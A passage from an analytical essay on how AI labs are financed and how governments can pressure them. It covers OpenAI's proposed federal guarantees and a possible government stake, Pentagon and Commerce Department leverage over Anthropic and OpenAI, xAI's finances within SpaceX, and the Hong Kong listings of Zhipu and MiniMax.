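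Income alone does not explain the decision either. OpenAI had much higher annualized revenue than Anthropic in February, and it signed with the Pentagon. Anthropic could afford to refuse because of its sales, but its leaders also had to want to. They refused less than the public argument suggested, since they had offered to drop all but two restrictions and were still exchanging drafts with Michael after Hegseth announced the designation.

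Anthropic won back some government business because of what its models could do. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix weaknesses in software.

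## Federal guarantees and a federal stake in OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for tax credits and loans for companies that build AI infrastructure, and its finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for chip purchases. In 2026 Altman discussed giving the government shares in the company. By early December 2026 the government had announced neither a guarantee nor a stake.

### The "backstop" of November 2025

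Friar raised the idea in a Wall Street Journal interview on 5 November 2025, saying the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Warren (2026), a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

Hours later, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". ITPro thought she had not directly asked for a bailout, while Tom's Hardware found her original words quite explicit. Both readings are reasonable, because a guarantee protects the lenders rather than the borrower. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips at 8% interest. If the government promised to repay the lenders after a default, they might charge 5%, saving the company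 $300 million a year. The government would pay nothing unless the company failed, but taxpayers would bear the risk that lenders had been charging for.

OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of support.

| Support | When OpenAI raised it | When the government pays |
|---|---|---|
| 35% tax credit for AI servers, data centres and grid parts | Letter of 27 October 2025 | When a company builds |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees for US manufacturers | Letter of 27 October 2025 | At the start, or after a default for guarantees |
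| Loans and tax credits for companies building AI infrastructure | Letter of 13 March 2025 | At the start, or when a company builds |
| Long-term government contracts for compute | Paper of June 2025 | As the capacity becomes available |

In the October letter to the White House, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that extending the existing tax credit for chip factories would "unlock private capital", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the same letter, OpenAI (2025) presented energy supply as a race with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51.

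Altman answered the criticism in a post on 6 November, reproduced in CIOL (2025). He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (PC Gamer). The next day he called the tax credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (Business Day, 2025).

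A company earns a tax credit by building, whereas a guarantee pays out only if the borrower defaults. The credit could still be worth more. On $10 billion of eligible spending it would come to $3.5 billion, while the hypothetical guarantee above would save $1.5 billion over five years. Much of the credit would go to the companies that own OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI would benefit if they charged it less.

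Government contracts for compute could also partly substitute for a guarantee, because lenders will finance a data centre if a reliable customer has promised to pay for it. In a June paper, OpenAI (2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" that would sign such contracts. In his November post, Altman supported a national reserve of computing power but said it should benefit the government and not private companies. In a later letter, Lehane asked Congress and the administration to address a "strategic compute shortage".

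David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Warren objected that Altman had ruled out guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centres. Federal loans or guarantees for the whole industry would still help OpenAI, which had promised to spend far more than it earned.

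### From a public wealth fund to a 5% stake

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Under his private proposal, several AI companies would donate shares to start a fund, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg (carried by the Miami Herald). In April 2026 OpenAI published a similar idea in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI.

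On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders made a much larger proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the biggest AI companies' stock, paid in shares. Three days later, Trump told reporters that a partnership between the companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

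The Financial Times reported around the start of July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. The talks were very preliminary, according to a person familiar with them cited in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes. Altman said on 9 July that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but did not publicly correct the 5% figure.

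| | Stake under discussion | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 5% | 50% |
| How the government gets it | Companies donate shares | Tax payable in shares |
| Say in decisions | Not settled | Votes and board seats |
| OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Anthropic, at its May 2026 valuation | $48.25 billion | $482.5 billion |
| Both, divided among 340 million Americans | About $270 each | About $2,700 each |

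At the November valuations, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion in OpenAI and $75 billion in Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The other values are calculated from these.

Trump said in June that he had spoken to all the companies. This surprised some of them, and the White House had not scheduled the meeting he described, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). A person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government said there had been no "conversations around equity". Anthropic does not reject the general idea, since it had supported investment accounts for citizens in its own paper, but it was in court against the government over the supply-chain designation.

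Trump never committed to taking a stake. When CNBC asked him about the 5% on 2 July, he talked about Intel, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026). In late September he told TIME that he would not nationalise the labs. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

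### What officials could already do

During these talks, officials were also deciding when labs could release their models. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting labs to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Participation was voluntary, but two cases that month showed that refusing could harm a lab.

The Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models briefly. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that the ban ended in late June after weeks of talks, during which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first gave only selected partners access to its GPT-5.6 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release them without approval. OpenAI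 released them to the public on 9 July, about two weeks late, after it said the government had approved the release.

The OpenAI case is well established, because Altman described the talks on television and said the company had made "many changes". The Anthropic case rests on press reports. Trump told CNBC that the government had recently stopped a "bad player" quickly and effectively, which fits those reports, though he named no company. OpenAI probably took the voluntary review more seriously after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

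The rules remained loose in the autumn. Trump told TIME that the Department of Justice and the FBI already served as a guardrail, according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). At the end of September he signed an agreement with AI leaders that he called morally binding. The companies promised internal safety teams, outside auditors and an independent committee, which the White House expects to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Without fixed rules, a lab's release dates can depend on the judgement of a few officials, which makes their goodwill more valuable.

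### Buying goodwill

An investor in both labs told Axios that the 5% proposal looked like a "political move" to gain the administration's favour. The argument that a stake would buy leniency has four steps:

1. Officials can delay or block a lab's models.
2. They go easier on companies that give the government shares or money.
3. This leniency is worth more to OpenAI than the shares.
4. The government would keep its side of the bargain.

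June's events show that officials have the power. Evidence that payment makes them more lenient comes from chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their Chinese chip revenue in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later, Tan agreed to give the government about 10% of the company, and he kept his job.

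The government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI do not clearly show that offering a stake wins better treatment. Anthropic got its ban lifted without offering shares, and officials held up GPT-5.6 more than a year after Altman had suggested a federal stake. Both labs changed their products before officials relented, and those changes may be enough to explain the reversals.

A 5% stake also looks expensive, because it would cost OpenAI's other shareholders $42.6 billion. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a pause at Anthropic, a two-week delay would cut OpenAI's value by about 0.5%, or $4.5 billion at the March valuation. The stake would therefore pay for itself only if it prevented delays totaling more than four months. A single ban could last that long, but neither of the summer's restrictions did.

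OpenAI would also have little protection after handing over the shares. The government could keep them and still block the next model, and a later president might not feel bound by an informal understanding. This is the hold-up problem again, with OpenAI as the party that commits first.

Critics worry that the government would favour a company it partly owned. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. But on the figures above, a 5% holder would lose only about $230 million from a two-week delay, too little to influence a decision about national security. Political pride may matter more. Trump brings up Intel's share price whenever interviewers ask about stakes, and a president who had promised voters a share of AI profits would not want to be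 blamed if the shares fell.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. OpenAI wants every lab to give the government a similar stake. That would reduce the unfairness between the labs that took part, but it would not help smaller developers and would put pressure on Anthropic to join.

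### Shares and control

Sacks, who had left his post by June, warned that a government with "direct ownership and control" could use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and reward approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His argument assumes that shares would let officials direct the labs, that officials would abuse that power, and that they could not do the same without shares.

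How much control shares give the government depends on their terms. The government's Intel shares come without board seats, and Lutnick said before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares and did not intend to meddle (Fortune (2025)). At U.S. Steel, a single "golden share" lets the government veto some company decisions. An ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would give officials little say, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

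Even half of Anthropic's voting shares would give the government only about 25% of the vote, because of the founders' special share. Sanders wrote that his bill would let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans, but to do that at Anthropic, it would have to override this structure. He and Sacks agree on what a large stake would do but disagree on whether it is desirable.

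Sacks's case is weakest in assuming that shares are necessary. Officials delayed GPT-5.6, shut off Anthropic's models and demanded unrestricted military use of Claude when the government owned no stake in either company. A small stake would add little to these powers, but a 50% stake with board seats would add a great deal, because the government could then decide what a lab builds as well as when it releases it.

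### What the public would get

People who favor sharing the gains expect AI to make a few companies extremely valuable while many citizens own no shares and some lose their jobs. A public stake would give everyone part of the increase in value. Trump also hoped it would make people like AI more.

The Intel deal is the main evidence that a federal stake can work. The government bought 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. About $5.7 billion of that was unused grant money under the CHIPS Act, a law that supports chip manufacturing, and $3.2 billion came from other programmes, according to NDTV. The stake was once worth as much as $61 billion but had fallen to about $41 billion by late October 2026 (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). That left a gain of $32 billion, about half the $60 billion Trump had claimed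 a month earlier.

One successful investment is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis for about 60% of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares. Politics may also have contributed to Intel's rise. Critics warned in Fortune (2025) that some customers might choose Intel to please Trump, and end up with worse chips.

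A federal stake in OpenAI would differ from both because the government would pay nothing for it, so taxpayers would have no investment to lose. Lichtenberg's phrase "a bailout in a blazer" does not fit the 5% proposal, since OpenAI would receive no cash. But the benefit would be small. At the March valuation, the 5% would be worth $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would give each person $5 a year.

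Taxes might serve the same purpose with fewer conflicts. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, and a 5% stake would add a claim to about another 4% of OpenAI's. But shares can gain value before a company makes a profit, and OpenAI may not owe much tax for years.

The Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, but a deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some of them want to investigate the stakes the administration already holds in 41 companies.

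### Companies that expect a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for a problem he saw in socialist economies around 1980. State-owned factories that lost money stayed open because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, cheap credit or higher prices. Managers came to expect this, so they had little reason to control costs or turn down doubtful investments.

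A government can act sensibly and still end up rescuing a lab. Suppose a lab has spent $20 billion on a half-built data centre and runs out of money. Finishing it would cost $10 billion, and the finished building would be worth $12 billion. The whole project loses $18 billion, but the first $20 billion is already spent, so paying the last $10 billion gains $2 billion. A lab that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid such projects, and a policy of refusing rescues deters the lab only if it believes in advance that the government will refuse.

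A company is "too big to fail" when its collapse would hurt so many others that a government feels it has to step in. Creditors who expect this lend at lower interest rates, which helps the company grow bigger.

Some people in the industry thought this was the real purpose of OpenAI's offer. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one told the Washington Examiner. If investors saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would end up worthless, and a federal stake cut that to 5%, the company's value would rise by 5.6%, slightly more than enough to make up for the 5% the other shareholders gave up. This works only if a rescue protects shareholders as well as creditors.

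In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren suggested that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have "no choice" but to rescue it. There is no direct evidence of such a plan, and a company short of cash has ordinary reasons to let partners borrow for it. Investors do not seem confident of federal support, since they charged OpenAI extra to borrow and held back from its autumn funding round.

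### If OpenAI failed

OpenAI had enough cash in late 2026 that it was not close to failing. If it did stop paying, the losses would fall first on the companies that build and rent out its computing capacity, and on their lenders.

| Who would lose | What is at risk | Ability to absorb the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $7.2 billion in unpaid bills and $24.1 billion in yearly revenue | Strong: net profit of $133.7 billion in the year to June |
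| Oracle | A $300 billion contract, part of a backlog that is about half OpenAI's | Weaker: it borrowed to build |
| CoreWeave | Data centres it financed with debt to serve OpenAI | Weak: it already has heavy debts |
| Lenders to OpenAI's partners | Almost $100 billion in November 2025 | Depends on who else rents the data centres |

The debt figures come from Warren's 2026 letter, which cites the Financial Times. If the lenders lost half their money, the loss would be about $50 billion, a little over a third of Microsoft's yearly profit. Partners have probably borrowed more since then, but even a loss three times as large would hardly be comparable to a banking crisis.

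Banks are unusual because depositors can all demand their money at once, and one bank's failure can cause runs on others. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that there is no parallel between banks and technology companies. Lenders to data centres cannot all demand early repayment in this way. OpenAI's customers could also move to Claude or Gemini, and Microsoft's licence lets it keep selling OpenAI's existing models until 2032. If OpenAI failed because rivals had taken its customers, those rivals would need its data centres. This supports Sacks's view that others would take its place.

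The answer would change if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen everywhere. Nobody would need the empty data centres, and Anthropic, with its own compute commitments to pay, would be in trouble too. The Bank of England warned about this kind of risk in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report. It expected about half of the industry's infrastructure spending over the next five years to come from outside finance, mostly debt. It said closer links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans.

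A government facing that kind of slump would have strong reasons to support lenders, but few reasons to rescue a particular lab. Giving OpenAI money would not bring customers back, and the same sum would protect more people if it went to the banks and funds that had lost money on the loans. OpenAI's size alone is therefore unlikely to force a rescue.

Officials could still rescue a lab for strategic reasons. In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him less than two weeks later, reportedly after intense lobbying from the White House. Trump said Huang was essential to the country's lead over China (Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*), and he could make the same argument for saving a lab. But the rescue of General Motors left its old shareholders with almost nothing, so OpenAI's investors could lose their money even if the government kept OpenAI's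 models running.

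## Labs with other sources of money: xAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade outside investors to pay for their growth, but other labs have different backers. xAI has belonged since February 2026 to SpaceX, which also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Zhipu's earlier investors include local governments.

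### xAI in SpaceX's accounts

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had always been one. It now reports a space business, a connectivity business (mainly Starlink, its satellite internet service) and an AI business.

| AI business, $ billion | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
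|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Of which probably from Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Operating result | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 | Profit |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

The first two columns come from SpaceX's prospectus of 1 June. The second-quarter figures are from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* and SiliconANGLE (2026). The third-quarter figures are from Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* reports that the AI business became profitable in the third quarter.

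In its results, SpaceX attributes 34.5% of third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", up from 19.5% in the second quarter, when the customer's contract began. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

SpaceX's AI business is much broader than the lab that makes Grok. It includes X, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that the whole business earned about a third less in the first quarter than Twitter alone did before Musk bought it. Third-quarter revenue also includes Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX had acquired, and rent from Google and the AI developer Reflection AI. Excluding revenue from Anthropic, the business brought in about $2.6 billion that quarter. Grok's own sales were an unknown part of that, so the ninefold growth in AI revenue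 over the year is weak evidence of demand for Grok.

### How much Starlink pays for

Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI's spending. SpaceX's figures allow a rough test of this by subtracting each business's capital spending from its adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of past investments, with some other costs left out. The result is a rough estimate of how much cash the business leaves for the rest of the company, or needs from it.

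| $ million | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity: adjusted EBITDA | 7,168 | 2,087 |
| Connectivity: capital spending | 4,178 | 1,332 |
| Cash left over | 2,990 | 755 |
| AI: adjusted EBITDA | −1,237 | −609 |
| AI: capital spending | 12,727 | 7,723 |
| Cash needed | 13,964 | 8,332 |
| Part of the need that Starlink could cover | 21% | 9% |

The 2025 column is hypothetical because SpaceX and xAI were still separate companies that year. In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink could have paid for less than a tenth of what the AI business needed. SpaceX had to get the rest from savings, borrowing or new investors.

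SpaceX's June listing brought in most of the new money. The company sold shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, and the banks running the sale then used an option to buy 83.3 million more. This raised the total to $85.7 billion, according to CNA's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*. At $135 a share, the full sale comes to $86.25 billion, so the published total probably excludes fees. Anthropic's $81.3 billion public offering in November was larger than SpaceX's initial $75 billion but smaller than its final total.

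Belonging to SpaceX therefore helped xAI mainly by giving it access to investors. Reuters' sources put orders for SpaceX's shares at more than $250 billion, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion five months later. Buyers were betting on AI as well as rockets, however. SpaceX told investors that most of its value would come from AI, which accounts for $26.5 trillion of its $28.5 trillion estimate of the markets open to it.

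Even this money will not last long at the planned rate of spending. SpaceX's free cash outflow was $10 billion in the third quarter, and it ended September with $51 billion in net cash (cash minus debts and leases). It expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the third-quarter amount. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, it will start 2027 with $20 billion to $26 billion in net cash.

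SpaceX also plans to add 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that one gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion. At that price, the plan would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, though lenders or partners could pay part of it. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, but thinks that, on an optimistic view, it could fund itself by 2028.

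### Renting to a rival

In February 2026, Musk wrote on X that Anthropic's AI was "misanthropic and evil". In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus and Colossus II, its data centres in the Memphis area.

The first contracts were for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and analysts multiplied this by 36 months to get $45 billion. Musk then wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* criticized the prospectus for not disclosing the short commitment. Under SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, either side can give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the same terms loosely.

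Anthropic's compute contracts with SpaceX have since grown to about $3.1 billion a month. Their firm periods end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic is therefore committed to pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026, which is seven months at the full rate.

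SpaceX has already built the data centres, and its largest customer can leave in a few months. Amazon avoided this risk with minimum payments. Without Anthropic's $5.0 billion, and with the same costs, SpaceX's third-quarter operating profit of $2.8 billion would have been a loss of $2.2 billion.

But the short contract favours SpaceX while chips are scarce. Rental rates are rising, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. If they rose by 20%, SpaceX could give notice and ask Anthropic for another $620 million a month, knowing that other labs would take the machines. Anthropic could demand a discount of the same size if rates fell by 20%.

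In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. His claim is believable as long as other customers are waiting, but would be much less so if there were a glut of capacity.

### Whom xAI has to persuade

An independent lab has to convince investors each time it raises money, whereas xAI has to convince Musk, who was due to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the listing. This would give him more control than Anthropic's founders have, since they do not choose most of their board. SpaceX's public shareholders can sell their shares but cannot replace the directors.

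Musk can also put SpaceX's interests ahead of the lab's. xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, and SpaceX now rents all of it to a competitor. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for its own models and is training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Claude, so the rental may not have hurt the lab much. But the AI business earns most of its money from a rival, which gives SpaceX a reason to rent out the next data centre too.

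Google DeepMind is in a similar position because Google funds it from its own profits, so its managers need Google's approval more than that of outside investors. Google still faces the chip shortage despite its wealth, and Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) mentions a reported $30 billion agreement for Google to use SpaceX's computing.

### A parent that works for the government

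SpaceX's rockets and satellites also give governments a way to pressure xAI. US agencies provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The agencies can end contracts without notice. SpaceX also needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies.

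xAI faced the same demand from the Pentagon as Anthropic did. On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted all lawful uses. Claude had been the only model in those systems.

A parent company's government business can make it more expensive for a lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Suppose a lab has a military contract worth $100 million a year, and refusing creates a 10% chance that the government halves its business with the parent. If the parent had SpaceX's 2025 government revenue, its expected loss would be $195 million a year, in addition to the loss of the lab's own contract.

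But the government would find such a threat hard to carry out. In 2025, SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station, and replacing it would take years. SpaceX also warned investors that it might put its own launches ahead of additional government contracts.

xAI's decision fits the prediction that companies comply with large customers, but it is weak evidence for it. Musk may have had no objection to the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with no rocket business to protect.

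The relationship has also benefited xAI. In January, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's Texas base that the military would use Grok, three days after SpaceX won a $739 million launch contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk And Hegseth Unveil Pentagon AI Plan Days After $739M SpaceX Deal* (2026). The timing alone does not show that the announcement and the contract were connected.

In June the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of illegally polluting the air near Memphis. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's Colossus II data centre was "vital" to national security (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). Anthropic's contract covers some of Colossus II's capacity, so the government was defending a data centre that served a company it had designated a supply-chain risk.

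Foreign governments can use the same connections. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's financial assets in the country because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX lists this case among its risks. Starlink operates in many countries whose governments might object to Grok's output and could threaten Starlink's business there in response.

xAI can refuse outside investors, because it no longer needs to ask them for money itself. It cannot refuse Musk. It could refuse a government only if Musk accepted the risk to the rest of SpaceX, which has more to lose than an independent lab but is also harder to replace.

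### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu, officially named Knowledge Atlas Technology, in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, followed a day later.

| Zhipu, million yuan | 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 191 | 724 |
| Net loss | About 3,000 | 2,360 | 3,180 (adjusted) |

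The Edge Singapore reported the 2024 revenue. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reported that year's loss and the half-year revenue. Caixin Global (2026) reported the half-year loss and attributed it mainly to research and computing. The full-year figures come from a June digest, also by Caixin Global (2026).

Zhipu's last loss figure leaves out some costs, so it does not show that the company's finances improved, and subtracting the half-year loss from it would not give the second-half loss. Revenue is easier to compare. It rose 132% in 2025 and was almost three times as high in the second half as in the first.

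Zhipu is much smaller than the American labs, with 2025 revenue of about $106 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's. Even its adjusted loss was 4.4 times its revenue, nearly three times OpenAI's ratio of operating loss to revenue that year.

Zhipu's listing raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $560 million), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. Caixin Global gives HK$4.17 billion, which is probably the amount after fees. The money would cover a little over a year of losses at the 2025 rate. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* incorrectly reports the sum raised as the company's valuation, which was about twelve times higher.

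Demand for the shares also looked stronger than it was. Individual investors asked for 1,159 times the shares set aside for them, but those shares were only a small part of the offering. Eleven large investors had already agreed to buy more than two-thirds of it.

By late June, Zhipu's shares had risen more than 17-fold and the company was worth $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). That was about 1,100 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 60 times recent revenue for Anthropic in December. The listing had offered only about 8% of the company, so trading in a small fraction of its shares probably set the price.

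The high price still improved Zhipu's position with investors. It planned to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, which would give new investors less than 2% of the company at the June valuation, compared with about a quarter at the January offer price. MiniMax was also considering a Shanghai listing.

### The state as investor and customer

Before it listed, Zhipu had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds, according to Webull. The Edge Singapore reports that its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, and that this support helped it win contracts from state-owned companies. These customers would rather have AI systems built for them than rent a model through a public cloud.

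Zhipu depends on public bodies for part of its capital and part of its sales. If customers buy from Zhipu partly because the state has invested in it, its revenue is weaker evidence of demand than the same revenue from unconnected buyers.

The Chinese government also regulates Zhipu. According to The Biggish, Zhipu warns investors in its prospectus about rules on content, data security and military use. Zhipu mainly serves institutions in China, so it has few other places to sell if officials or state-owned customers turn against it, whereas Anthropic could replace its Pentagon income within days.

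### Money that cannot buy chips

US export controls restrict Zhipu's access to the most advanced chips, according to Particle News. Anthropic could pay extra for computing when it ran short, but a Chinese lab with plenty of cash may find no seller allowed to supply the chips it wants.

In terms of Nash's model, the controls remove some of the lab's outside options. A supplier in China with good chips can charge more because the lab cannot buy from an American company instead. Zhipu's share price has soared, but it cannot pay the US government to lift the controls.

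The shortage of computing capacity gives Zhipu and MiniMax some power over their customers, because a lab that cannot serve everyone can turn away those who will not pay more. By June 2026, both labs had raised the prices they charge other companies for access to their models. Caixin Global attributes the increases to strong demand and limited computing capacity.

Zhipu could therefore refuse small customers, and by mid-2026 it could probably refuse any single private investor, but it could not easily refuse the Chinese state. It also had little to offer the US officials who decide which chips it can buy. MiniMax had the same pricing power and was in the same position with both governments.
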